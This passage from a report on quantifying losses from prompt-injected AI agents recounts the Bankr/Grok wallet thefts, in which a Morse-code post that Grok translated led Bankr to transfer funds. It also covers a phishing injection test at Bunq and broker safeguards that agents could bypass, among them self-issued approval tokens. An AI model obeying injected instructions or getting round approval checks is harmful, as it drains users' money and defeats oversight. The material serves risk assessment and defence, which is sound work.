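The 13 systems include six of the eight broker interfaces. Of the 17 systems that weren't hand-picked, 11 could reach an unbounded loss, so the hand-picked projects don't explain the result.

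Several safeguards would do less than a deployer might expect. Four of the 13 systems cap the size of an order, but selling even one unprotected call has no maximum loss. Two products, from Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, require the customer to approve every order, but the customer may not notice that a routine order that brings in money is missing its protective half. At tastytrade, the agent needs a token from a trial run before it can place an order, but it can request and redeem the token itself. Webull's code contains limits on order value and quantity, but its checks for option orders never use them. A deployer filling in the table of tools should therefore test each limit by trying to exceed it.

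A system that limits losses can still be unsafe. Robinhood and Alpaca don't let agents sell unprotected options, but an agent can still sell a put backed by cash in the account. If the stock falls below the strike price, the account has to buy 100 shares per contract at that price and bear the loss.

The scores reflect what developers had documented, so a safeguard that a broker runs but doesn't mention counts as missing. One person did the scoring with help from language models, and the study didn't test whether a second person would agree. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a real loss by an autonomous options agent. The study is good evidence that very large losses are possible on many of these systems, but a deployer can't use it to estimate the average loss.

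### Two thefts in May 2026

The best-documented thefts involve Bankr, a service that trades and sends cryptocurrency in response to plain-language orders. When an account on the social network X interacts with Bankr, Bankr automatically creates a wallet for that account. Grok, the AI model built into X, has one of these wallets.

On 4 May 2026, an agent called Bankr sent 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB from Grok's wallet to a stranger. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), the attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankr. The translation was an order to send the tokens, and Bankr carried it out. An earlier version of Bankr had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left that protection out when they rewrote the agent.

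BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first gave the wallet a Bankr membership token, which unlocked its full transfer functions. A table of the wallet's tools made the day before the attack would have shown a much smaller possible loss, unless it accounted for outsiders changing the wallet's permissions.

Estimates of the sum vary because the token's price moved. BeInCrypto values the tokens at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer, and CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives $150,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000. These records draw on overlapping posts and press reports, so their agreement adds little certainty.

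Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. At BeInCrypto's valuation, that leaves a net loss of about $35,000. The DRB Task Force, a group from that community, calls the case outright theft and disputes how the recovery happened, saying the attacker offered to return the 80% only after members had discovered his personal details. If that account is right, an attacker who stayed anonymous might have kept all the funds.

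On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its users' wallets. The size of the loss and its cause are both uncertain. The Merkle (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more, while the security firm SlowMist lists it as $440,000. The higher figure may come from SlowMist's founder, Yu Xian, who identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000 (Bitcoinist, 2026). If SlowMist listed that balance as the loss, its figure may include money from other sources and leave out money the attacker had already moved. Bitcoinist says nobody has confirmed the total, though some users reported losing up to $150,000 from a single wallet.

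Yu Xian attributed the second theft to the same weakness, Bankr's trust in Grok's output. But his post, as The Merkle quotes it, takes this explanation from a reply by Bankr's bot, which is weak evidence. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account. He suspected that the attacker had obtained the private keys, the secret codes that control a wallet. Bankr told victims to create new wallets on a clean device and check for malware, which would make sense if he was right. If he was, this wasn't a prompt injection loss. Because the cause is unclear, a deployer who collects past cases should mark this one as doubtful.

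### What two cases can show

The two thefts show that a few public messages can cause a loss of more than $100,000, but they are very weak evidence about the average loss. Both hit the same service within about two weeks, possibly through the same weakness, so they may be little more than one observation. The amounts stolen also depended on what the wallets happened to hold.

Cryptocurrency cases are easier to find because the transfers appear on a public ledger. A manufacturer that paid $170,000 to a thief's bank account would have little reason to announce it and might never learn that a hidden instruction was the cause. Small thefts from private accounts probably go unreported for the same reasons. The public cases could therefore be larger or smaller than a typical theft, and a deployer can't correct for this without knowing about the unreported ones.

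### The typical theft and the average theft

With so few cases, a deployer has to assume a shape for the range of possible losses. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. It has two parameters. Half of all loss events cost more than the median, *m*, and the spread, *σ*, is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The average is:

Average severity = *m* × e^(*σ*²/2)

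Suppose the median is $20,000 and the spread is 2 (invented figures). The factor e^(*σ*²/2) is then e², or 7.39, so the average is about $148,000. Only about 16% of loss events cost more than this average, so most victims would think it far too high. At the same spread, the manufacturer's average of $300,000 corresponds to a median of about $41,000.

The spread matters a great deal, as the table shows for the same median of $20,000.

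| Spread (*σ*) | Average loss | Exceeded in one loss event out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $62,000 | $655,000 |
| 2 | $148,000 | $2.1 million |
| 2.5 | $455,000 | $6.7 million |

Raising the spread from 2 to 2.5 triples the average theft without changing the median. Few people have an intuition for the standard deviation of a logarithm, so it is easier to ask a fraud investigator what amount half of thefts would exceed and what amount only a tenth would exceed. The spread is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second amount to the first, divided by 1.28. If the answers are $20,000 and $260,000, the spread is ln(13)/1.28, or 2.0.

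An average of past losses can easily be too low because it may leave out the rare, very large ones. With a spread of 2, the largest 1% of losses account for 37% of all the money lost, and a record of 50 losses has a 61% chance of containing none of them. A firm with only two or three past losses has almost no information about the largest ones.

A lognormal curve has no upper limit, so capping it at the largest reachable loss improves the estimate. If the manufacturer counts every loss above $10.6 million as exactly $10.6 million, the average falls from $148,000 to about $138,000, even though the cap affects fewer than one loss event in 1,000. An options agent with no maximum loss can't be capped this way, so its estimated average depends much more on the assumed spread of losses.

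A single curve may also fit poorly if a firm faces two very different kinds of theft, such as one diverted invoice and a change to a supplier's stored bank details. The manufacturer should estimate the frequency and range of losses separately for each. Otherwise, many small thefts would lower the curve's loss estimates and obscure the risk from changed bank details.

### Borrowing figures from payment fraud

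Business email compromise is the closest established crime to hijacking an invoice agent. A criminal poses as a supplier or a manager by email and persuades an employee to pay a new account. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 such complaints for 2024, with reported losses of about $2.77 billion, or $129,000 per complaint. A thief who hijacks an invoice agent would be after the same payments, so this average is a reasonable check on an estimate of the loss. The manufacturer's $300,000 is more than twice as high, which might be right for a firm with large suppliers but would need to be justified.

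An average doesn't determine the spread. An average of $129,000 implies a median of about $17,500 if the spread is 2 and about $42,000 if it is 1.5. The complaints also come from firms of every size, and many victims never complain to the FBI.

An agent could lose more or less than an employee would. It could lose more because a hijacked agent may pay a hundred false invoices before anyone looks, while an employee who has paid one may become suspicious at the second. It could lose less because a criminal can telephone an employee, apply pressure for days and persuade them to seek an exception to a limit, while an agent can't seek an exception to a limit that its software enforces. The fraud figures reflect controls designed for people, so they are least reliable for firms that removed those controls when they introduced the agent.

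The deployer's own records provide better figures for single diverted payments. If a thief could alter any invoice with equal ease, the possible losses are the amounts of last year's invoices. Suppose the manufacturer paid 900 invoices of $5,000 and 100 of $400,000 (invented figures). A thief who altered one at random would take $44,500 on average, but a thief who could choose would go after the large ones. With these records, the deployer needs the fraud data mainly to check how often thieves get more than one payment before somebody stops them.

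### Getting the money back

These figures are gross losses, meaning the sums that leave the account. The net loss also depends on how much the firm recovers, which depends heavily on the type of payment.

A cardholder can dispute a card payment, and the card network may take the money back from the merchant. With an ordinary bank transfer, the sender's bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money, which works best while the money is still in the account. Instant transfers arrive within seconds, so a thief can move the money on before the victim calls the bank. A cryptocurrency transfer cannot be recalled, so the victim needs the thief's cooperation or an exchange willing to freeze the funds.

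In 2024, the FBI's recovery team froze around $560 million, about two thirds of the money in the roughly 3,000 transfers it tried to stop. That is only about a fifth of the year's reported losses from business email compromise, and some of the frozen money may have come from other frauds. Because speed matters so much, two thirds is a plausible recovery rate for a firm that notices a theft the same day, but far too optimistic for one that finds out when a supplier complains about not being paid.

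Payment systems built for agents may offer less protection than their descriptions suggest. Some use escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer receives what it paid for. Mao and colleagues report that OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had announced escrow and dispute handling for its agent payment protocol but still described both as forthcoming. They also cite an unaudited figure of more than $3 million paid between agents on another platform, Virtuals, without escrow or verification. Virtuals' newer protocol has escrow, but an evaluator agent may decide whether to release the money, so an attacker who fools that agent can get paid. Deployers should count on escrow only if it is running in the version they use.

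In the formula for expected annual loss, full recovery reduces the number of loss events, and partial recovery, like the 80% in the Grok case, reduces their severity. If the manufacturer recovers all the money from a quarter of its thefts and an average of 40% from the rest (invented figures), it should multiply the number of thefts by 75% and the average amount stolen by 60%.

### Who bears the loss

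When nobody can recover the money, who pays depends on the law and the parties' contracts. The main rules date from before AI agents could make payments, and the central question is whether a payment caused by an injection counts as authorised. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, as saying that banks hold customers responsible for an AI they have authorised to act. According to the article, American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by an AI. Painter's company sells identity checks that would address this problem, and he is describing the banks' position, which a court might reject.

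The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E limit US consumers' liability for unauthorised transfers. The limit is $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days. But these limits generally don't cover transfers by someone the customer gave access to, unless the customer has already told the bank to stop honouring that person's transfers. A bank could argue that the agent is such a person, or that it is just the customer's tool. The customer could reply that the thief caused the payment and never had permission. A similar dispute arises over credit cards, where a $50 limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had actual or apparent authority.

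US businesses have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most commercial bank transfers, the customer generally bears the loss from an order that passed a commercially reasonable security procedure, provided the customer and the bank had agreed on that procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who gained access through its own systems. The manufacturer would find this hard to prove, because its agent used valid credentials and the attack arrived in its own inbox.

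In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive requires banks to refund unauthorised payments promptly, and customers bear at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Banks can agree on different liability terms with business customers. The UK has similar rules for unauthorised payments, with a £35 limit. Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse people whom a fraudster tricks into authorising a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. This scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities. It is unclear whether it covers a customer whose agent was tricked, because it was designed for human victims.

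A contract can also remove protection a customer expected. Banyan Hill's *AI Agents Are Acting on Their Own*, an investment newsletter, says that customers who give agents access to their accounts often break bank rules requiring people to log in themselves. A bank could cite such a breach to resist a claim. The agent's supplier may also owe little, since software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer has paid. For a first estimate, a business that deploys an agent should assume it bears the whole unrecovered sum, and reduce that figure only on the basis of a written term or legal advice.

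### When the users lose the money

The deployer and the victim may be different parties. Bankr promised to reimburse the owners of the 14 wallets. If they lost $170,000 and Bankr kept its promise, Bankr would bear the whole loss. Adding the reimbursement to the users' original loss would count the same money twice. Without the promise, Bankr's direct loss might have been close to zero, but its users would have been no safer.

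A bank can face the same situation without its agent making any payment. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 with an injection in the transfer's description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and could show a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. A customer who fell for it might lose thousands of euros, while the bank's loss would depend on refund rules and its own decisions.

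A deployer should therefore estimate its own losses to set its budget, and separately estimate the harm to users before any compensation to judge whether the agent is safe enough to offer. A deployer that looked only at its own losses could make a dangerous product seem cheap by refusing refunds. The number of users one attack can reach is a separate question, because one weakness may affect many accounts at once.

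### Costs beyond the stolen money

Cleaning up after a theft also takes the deployer time and money. Suppose a thief diverts $200,000 from the manufacturer and the bank recovers $90,000 (all figures here are invented). The manufacturer still owes its supplier $200,000, but this isn't a second loss, because it would have paid that for the goods anyway. It spends $35,000 on investigators and lawyers, and $20,000 on staff who process invoices by hand while the agent is offline. The net loss is $165,000, a third of which comes from the clean-up.

 

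Such costs matter most for small thefts, because investigating a $5,000 theft can cost as much as investigating a $200,000 one. If every loss event adds $25,000 in costs, the median in the lognormal example more than doubles, from $20,000 to $45,000, while the average rises only from $148,000 to $173,000. A firm that expects frequent small thefts should therefore estimate these costs carefully, while a firm worried about one very large theft can use a rougher estimate.

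An injected agent may also leak data, such as suppliers' account numbers or customers' addresses. The firm may then have to notify the people affected, and criminals can use the data for further fraud. Fines for lost data don't depend on the sum stolen, so even an attack that steals no money can have a large cost. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, fines for the most serious violations can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though actual fines are usually far lower. The deployer should estimate attacks that only leak data as a separate kind of loss event, because the table of payment tools doesn't include them.

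## Computing expected and tail loss

A deployer can find the expected annual loss by multiplication alone. The 99% loss and the expected shortfall take more work because they depend on how large a single loss can be and how often several losses fall in the same year. The usual method is to randomly simulate many thousands of possible years, add up the losses in each, and sort the totals by size.

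### New figures for the manufacturer

The earlier estimates for the manufacturer counted single invoices. The rest of the example counts campaigns, because some published tests measure the chance of a breach within a fixed number of attempts.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns a year | 4 | Invented |
| Attempts per campaign | 15 | Invented, to match the benchmark |
| Chance that a campaign leads to a breach | 2% or 20% | Measured for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
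| Share of breaches that pass the payment checks | 50% | Invented |
| Median cost of a loss event | $20,000 | Invented |
| Spread of the cost (*σ*) | 2 | Invented |

The two breach chances come from the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic ran. They already cover all 15 attempts, so the number of attempts doesn't enter the multiplication again. Each breach causes at most one loss event, and the cost is what the manufacturer has lost after any recovery. The frequency, written *λ*, is:

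*λ* = campaigns a year × chance of a breach × share that pass the checks

At 2%, this gives 4 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.04 loss events a year, or one every 25 years. At 20%, it gives 0.4, or one every two and a half years.

### Making up a year

The deployer sets a range for each input it doesn't know exactly, and the computer draws a value from that range. Every input is fixed in the basic example so that readers can check the results by hand.

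The computer next draws the number of loss events in the year, *N*. It uses the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events that happen independently:

P(*N* = *k*) = e^(−*λ*) × *λ*ᵏ / *k*!

At a frequency of 0.4 loss events a year, about 67% of years have none, 27% have one, 5% have two and just under 1% have more.

Each loss event then gets its own random cost. For a lognormal distribution, the cost is the median times e^(*σz*), where *z* is a random number from the standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1). If a year has one loss event and *z* is 1.3, the manufacturer loses $20,000 × e^2.6, or about $269,000. If another year has two events, with *z* at −0.5 and 0.9, the manufacturer loses about $7,400 and $121,000, or about $128,000 in total.

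The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
repeat 1,000,000 times:
    draw each uncertain input from its range
    rate   = campaigns * breach_chance * pass_share
    events = random Poisson number with average rate
    total  = 0
    repeat events times:
        z     = random standard normal number
        total = total + median * exp(spread * z)
    save total

sort the saved totals
expected annual loss = average of all totals
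99% loss             = smallest of the largest 10,000 totals
expected shortfall   = average of the largest 10,000 totals
```

Actuaries call this a compound Poisson model because it combines a Poisson number of events with a random cost for each. The number of loss events follows the Poisson distribution exactly if the yearly number of campaigns is also Poisson, with an average of four. If there are exactly four campaigns every year, the difference is small. At a 20% breach chance, 34% of years would then have a loss, compared with 33% under the Poisson model.

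### Checking the results by hand

Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, reviews the formulas for this model. Two of them are exact, with *m* for the median cost:

Expected annual loss = *λ* × *m* × e^(*σ*²/2)

Share of years with some loss = 1 − e^(−*λ*)

The average loss event costs $20,000 × e², or about $147,800. At 0.04 events per year, the expected annual loss is about $5,900. The probability of at least one loss in a year is 1 − e^(−0.04), or about 3.9%. This is below 5%, so the 95% loss is zero.

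No exact formula exists for the 99% loss, but Shevchenko gives an approximation that works when costs are heavy-tailed. It assumes that one large loss, and not several moderate ones, makes a year very bad. If there are 0.04 loss events a year, a loss that only a quarter of them exceed will occur in about 1% of years. So *z* is now the point on the bell curve that a random draw exceeds with probability 0.01/*λ*:

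99% loss ≈ *m* × e^(*σz*)

A standard normal draw exceeds 0.674 a quarter of the time, so the 99% loss is about $20,000 × e^1.35, or $77,000. For the 99.9% loss, replacing 0.01 with 0.001 gives a probability of 2.5%, a *z* of 1.96, and a loss of about $1.0 million.

The expected shortfall at the 1% level follows from the same *z*. Φ(*x*) is the chance that a draw from the bell curve falls below *x*, which spreadsheets have as a built-in function:

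Expected shortfall ≈ expected annual loss × Φ(*σ* − *z*) / 0.01

Here Φ(1.326) is 0.91, the share of the manufacturer's long-run losses that comes from the worst 1% of years, when losses exceed $77,000. The result is about $540,000.

| Result | 2% breach chance | 20% breach chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $5,900 | $59,000 |
| Years with some loss | 3.9% | 33% |
| 95% loss | $0 | $200,000 |
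| 99% loss | $77,000 | $1.0 million |
| 99.9% loss | $1.0 million | $5.5 million |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | $540,000 | $3.1 million |

The $1.0 million figure appears twice because a loss that happens one year in a thousand happens one year in a hundred when it is ten times as frequent. These results also omit a cap at the manufacturer's largest reachable loss, which would limit losses in the most extreme simulated years.

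Anyone who writes their own program can test it on a case that Shevchenko worked out by four methods. With a frequency of 0.1, a median of 1 and a spread of 2, the 99.9% loss should be 105.36. The approximation gives 104.9. The approximation is much less reliable when losses are frequent and their spread is small, and Shevchenko found it very bad with 100 losses a year and a spread of 1.

### How many years to simulate

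Two runs of the same program give different answers, and the gap can be large when losses are rare. With 1,000 simulated years, the 95% interval for the manufacturer's 99% loss at a 2% breach chance is about $29,000 to $210,000. With 100,000 years, the interval narrows to about $70,000 to $85,000, and with a million to about $75,000 to $79,000. Shevchenko recommends at least 100,000 years for the 99.9% loss.

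The simulated average also settles slowly, because it depends on a few very large losses that a short run may miss. After 100,000 simulated years, it could easily still be $1,000 away from the true $5,900. It is safer to calculate the expected annual loss with the formula and use the simulation for the tail. If the simulated average is far from the formula's result after a million years, the program probably contains a mistake.

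### The same model in banks

Banks have long used this model for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, failed processes and broken systems. According to *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010), a bank splits its losses by business line and type of event, models frequency and severity separately in each group, and combines them into an annual total.

The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* set the conditions under which a bank could use its own model to decide how much capital to hold. The model had to meet a standard comparable to the 99.9th percentile of losses over one year. The bank could choose the distribution but had to show that its model captured severe tail losses. It also needed five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach. Where a bank had few losses and a heavy tail, the rules allowed expert scenarios to count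 for more than the data. Most agent deployers are in that position or have no recorded losses at all.

Regulators have since stopped using internal models for this purpose. The European Banking Authority's *Policy Advice on the Basel III Reforms* describes the single standardised approach that replaces the three earlier ones. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) criticised the Basel Committee's proposed formula as unstable and insensitive to risk, so the change didn't settle which method estimates losses better. But supervisors had found banks' internal models complex and their results hard to compare, even with years of data. A deployer should put little trust in its own estimate of the 99.9% loss and use it mainly to compare one set-up of the agent with another.

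### The FAIR method for cyber risk

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) applies the same split to computer security. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* divides risk into the frequency of loss events and their magnitude. It then divides the frequency into how often attackers act and vulnerability, the probability that an attack becomes a loss. For the manufacturer, attackers act four times a year, and multiplying the breach chance by the share that pass the checks gives a vulnerability of 1% or 10%.

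The standard lets the analyst choose the distributions. It mentions the Poisson distribution for the number of attacks and the lognormal for fat-tailed losses, so the manufacturer's model is an ordinary FAIR analysis applied to an unusual kind of attack.

FAIR's most useful contribution is a way to set the ranges. The analyst gives a low and a high value and should be 90% sure the true value lies between them. To test this, the analyst imagines choosing between two bets that could win $1,000. One pays if the true value falls inside the range, the other if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An analyst who would choose the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range.

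The same kind of range gives the two parameters of a lognormal cost. If 90% of loss events cost between *L* and *H*, then:

Median = √(*L* × *H*)  and  *σ* = ln(*H*/*L*) / 3.29

With a median loss of $20,000 and a spread of 2, 90% of the manufacturer's loss events would cost between about $750 and $540,000.

### What moves the result

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the 2% breach chance.

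| Change | Expected annual loss | 99% loss | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,900 | $77,000 | $540,000 |
| Median cost $40,000 | $11,800 | $154,000 | $1.1 million |
| Eight campaigns a year | $11,800 | $200,000 | $950,000 |
| Spread 1.5 | $2,500 | $55,000 | $200,000 |
| Spread 2.5 | $18,200 | $108,000 | $1.8 million |
| Breach chance 20% | $59,000 | $1.0 million | $3.1 million |

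Raising the spread from 2 to 2.5 triples both the average cost of a loss event and the expected annual loss. The 99% loss rises by only 40%, because loss events are so rare that a quarter of them cost more than that threshold. The 99.9% loss rises from $1.0 million to $2.7 million. A deployer that watched only its 99% loss could therefore miss an error in the spread, the input whose errors affect the results most.

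Doubling the number of campaigns raises the average loss as much as doubling the median cost does. But it raises the 99% loss more than doubling the median cost does, because the one-in-a-hundred year then falls further up the steep part of the cost curve.

The breach chance has the largest effect in the table, but it also changes the most, rising tenfold while the other inputs at most double. The comparison between the two models is reliable only to the extent that the benchmark resembles the manufacturer's workflow.

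### Why the uncertainty belongs inside the simulation

Replacing the spread's range with its midpoint and running the simulation once gives the wrong answer. Suppose the manufacturer thinks that spreads of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 are equally likely. At the midpoint of 2, the expected annual loss is $5,900 and the expected shortfall is $540,000. If the program instead draws one of the three values for each simulated year, these rise to $8,900 and about $830,000, because a spread of 2.5 increases the rare losses by much more than a spread of 1.5 reduces them. The 99% loss hardly changes, at about $74,000.

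Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly (2007), in *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk*, describe the correct order, which is to draw the parameters first and then simulate the year with them. In their experience, banks usually skipped the first step. Their worked example had 62 recorded losses from four simulated years, with the same spread of 2. Allowing for the remaining parameter uncertainty raised the 99.9% loss under all three models they fitted. The manufacturer has no recorded losses, so its parameters are far more uncertain.

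Luo and colleagues also warn about records that leave out small losses. If a firm logs only thefts above, say, $10,000 and treats the log as complete, it underestimates both how often thefts happen and how widely their costs vary. At a spread of 2, this mistake could cut the estimated 99.9% loss by more than half.

Expected annual loss is proportional to the breach chance, so the average breach chance is enough to calculate it. Uncertainty about the breach chance does change the pattern of losses, because an average can hide a few weak workflows among many strong ones, as it did in the computer-use test. In an extreme case, campaigns always succeed against one workflow in five and never against the rest. The average breach chance is still 20%, and the average expected loss is still $59,000.

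| Method | Years with some loss | Decades with some loss |
|---|---|---|
| Use the average breach chance | 33% | 98% |
| Draw weak or strong workflow first | 17% | 20% |

A firm with the weak workflow would expect two loss events and almost $300,000 in losses a year, while a firm with a strong one would lose nothing to these attacks. To calculate ten-year losses correctly, the program must draw the workflow type once and keep it for all ten years, because redrawing it each year would treat a permanent weakness as one that is present only in some years.

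The basic model also assumes that frequency and severity are unrelated. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) simulates a fleet of customer-service agents in which both increase together. Under normal conditions, irreversible transfers with a median of $80,000 occur with a probability of 0.5%. After a trigger, the probability rises to 10%, and the chance of recovering from other harmful actions falls. These figures are illustrative, but a link between frequency and severity is plausible because a new attack that defeats the agent may also defeat the checks that limit each loss.

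Suppose that in one year out of ten, such an attack raises the manufacturer's frequency from 0.04 to 0.4 and the median cost from $20,000 to $50,000 (invented figures). Averaging the frequency and the mean cost separately across years, then multiplying them, gives an expected annual loss of about $12,900. The correct figure is $20,100, because the high frequency and the high cost occur in the same years. The remedy is again to draw the kind of year first, then use the frequency and cost for that kind of year.

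### From test results to dollars

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, tried to convert security test results directly into monetary values. They built a system that answers questions from a store of documents containing 100,000 lines of made-up names and social security numbers, and ran it on a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They then used Garak, an automated testing tool, to attack the system in five ways, including prompt injection and attempts to extract personal data. They repeated the tests with each of three safeguards.

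They first estimated the prompt injections' chance of success with Laplace's rule of succession, (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for *s* successes in *n* attempts. The rule never gives exactly zero or one. All 500 injections worked on the unprotected system, so the estimate was 501/502, or 99.8%.

A simulation of 10,000 trials drew a cost for each success from a triangular distribution, which needs only a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. For prompt injection these were $1,000, $10,000 and $150,000. The distribution's mean is the average of these three values, about $53,700, so the expected loss should be about $53,600. The simulation gave $53,718.

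Across the five kinds of attack, the expected loss was $313,712 without safeguards and $18,966 with access control. Moulton and colleagues divided the difference by the safeguard's assumed cost of $30,000 a year and reported a return of $9.83 per dollar. The same method gave returns of $5.97 for redacting personal data and $0.05 for filtering the model's output.

The arithmetic is right, but the $9.83 return per dollar compares a loss per attack with a cost per year. It holds only if the system faces exactly one attack of each kind every year. With one of each every 20 years, access control would return $0.49 per dollar and lose money. With ten of each a year, it would return $98. The tests don't show which attack rate is closest to the real one.

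The method also treats every successful test as a costly breach. The costs come from an IBM report on data breaches, but a test counts as a success whenever the model follows the planted instructions. The manufacturer's calculation has a separate term for breaches that pass the payment checks, and the calculation for a document system needs a similar term for successful attacks that cause real harm.

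When no attack succeeds, the estimated loss depends mostly on how many attempts the researchers made. With access control, none of 50 attempts extracted personal data, so Laplace's rule gave a chance of 1/52 and an expected loss of about $3,600. If none of 500 attempts had succeeded, the expected loss would have been about $370 for the same safeguard. The result is also weaker evidence for access control than it seems, because the researchers modelled it by making the personal data unavailable to the system, so no attack could have extracted it.

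The two safeguards that stopped this leak had the same estimated chance of failure and the same range of costs. Their simulated losses were $3,157 and $3,685, a difference that random draws alone can explain. The triangular distribution also can't produce a prompt injection loss above $150,000, the maximum the researchers chose, which limits its use for estimating losses in bad years.

The ranking of the three safeguards may still hold, since they all had the same assumed cost. But the ranking depends on the five attacks being equally frequent and on results from one small model, on which every injection succeeded. To reuse the method, a deployer would need to multiply each expected loss by the number of attacks a year and by the chance that a successful attack costs money.

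### Common errors

Simpler calculations also leave out how often attacks occur. Cloud Native CISO's *Prompt Injection Isn’t a Mystery* suggests testing an application with 100 malicious prompts. If 40 succeed and a successful attack could cost $250,000, it calls the product, $100,000, the expected risk. That is the expected loss from one attack, provided every success costs the full $250,000. With one attack every ten years, the expected annual loss is $10,000, and with ten attacks a year it is $1 million. Multiplying a success rate by an account's balance or a whole system's value is worse, because few thefts take everything.

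The opposite mistake is to treat the success rate per attempt as a yearly probability. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 5. Using that rate as the yearly chance of a breach would put the manufacturer's expected annual loss at about $150, whereas the campaign figures give $5,900. A success rate has to be stated per attempt, per campaign or per year, and the frequency has to use the same unit.

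A third error can come from descriptions of FAIR, such as TechTarget's *Using the FAIR model to quantify cyber-risk*, that tell readers to multiply the frequency of loss events by their magnitude. This gives the correct average loss but can give the wrong tail. If a program draws one cost for each simulated year and multiplies it by the event frequency of 0.04, every year has a small loss and no year has the full cost of a large one. The manufacturer's 99.9% loss would be about $390,000 instead of $1.0 million, and its expected shortfall $220,000 instead of $540,000. For each year, the program has to draw a whole number of loss events and a separate cost for each event.

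Many calculations give only the average loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, evaluates prices by how closely they match the expected loss, which is the chance of failure times the average severity. That suits an insurer with thousands of customers, but the manufacturer's average of $5,900 doesn't show that one year in a thousand could cost it more than $1 million.

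A tail measure can fail in the same way if it excludes the worst outcomes. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) runs 1,000 simulations of a data-poisoning attack and takes its worst case from the years between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which leaves out the worst tenth. For the manufacturer with a 2% chance of a breach, every year in that range has zero loss, so the worst case would also be zero.

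*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, suggests adding a stressed loss, meaning the loss in one severe but plausible scenario. The estimate must list its assumptions but doesn't need a probability. In the obvious scenario for the manufacturer, a thief changes the largest supplier's bank details and takes $8 million before the supplier complains. Managers can decide whether the firm would survive that loss without first agreeing on how often it will happen.

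### The objection that it is all guesswork

Most of the manufacturer's inputs are invented, and a real firm would have to estimate many of its own, so a simulation may only make guesses look scientific. Rohan Amin, JP Morgan's chief information security officer, calls an estimate of the loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess" in *Modelling cyber risk*, an article on how banks use FAIR.

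He is right about the inputs, and the results should reflect that. The Open Group requires that results be no more precise than the data behind them. A report should therefore give an expected annual loss of $5,911 as "about $6,000", next to the $60,000 figure for the higher breach chance. The FAIR Institute's *Analysts Guide to Cyber Risk Data Sources* (2025) separates measured, estimated and derived data, and a deployer can label its inputs the same way. In the manufacturer's case, only the breach chance is measured, and that measurement was made by someone else on other tasks.

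But a manager who approves the agent without a calculation is also guessing, and nobody can examine that guess. The calculation can also show when a rough estimate is good enough. Suppose the agent saves $150,000 a year in staff time (an invented figure). At an average cost of $148,000 per loss event, the expected annual loss would cancel the savings only if thieves succeeded about once a year. The manager can therefore decide that the agent pays for itself on average without knowing whether the true frequency is 0.04 or 0.4 events a year. That difference matters a great deal, however, in deciding whether the firm can bear the risk of a $1 million loss.

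A harder objection is that nobody can check the estimate. *Frequency modeling alone can't validate a FAIR estimate*, a company blog post, points out that an analyst can follow FAIR exactly and still be wrong, and that the method has no step for detecting the error. This is hard to dispute for the tail, since testing a 99th-percentile loss would take centuries of data and no agent will run unchanged for that long.

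The manufacturer can test the frequency sooner, using its own loss record. At 0.04 loss events a year, the probability of five years without a loss is 82%. At 0.4, it is 14%, so five years without a loss would be fair evidence for the lower figure, as long as the manufacturer would have noticed a theft. It can measure other inputs immediately, by counting campaigns in its mail logs and by sending harmless fake payment orders through its checks to see how many get through. The spread of the costs is the hardest to test, because it depends mainly on large thefts that the manufacturer has not yet suffered.

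## When one attack works against many accounts

The manufacturer may rent its payment agent from a provider that runs the same model and tools for a thousand other firms. An attack that works on one of these accounts may work on many. Many customers can then lose money in the same week, which makes the provider's worst years far more expensive than its average year.

Suppose the provider has 1,000 accounts, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $5,000, and reimburses every customer (all figures are invented). The expected annual loss is 1,000 × 1% × $5,000, or $50,000. If the losses are independent, about ten accounts lose money in a typical year, and the chance that more than 18 do is below 1%. The 99% loss is therefore 18 × $5,000, or $90,000.

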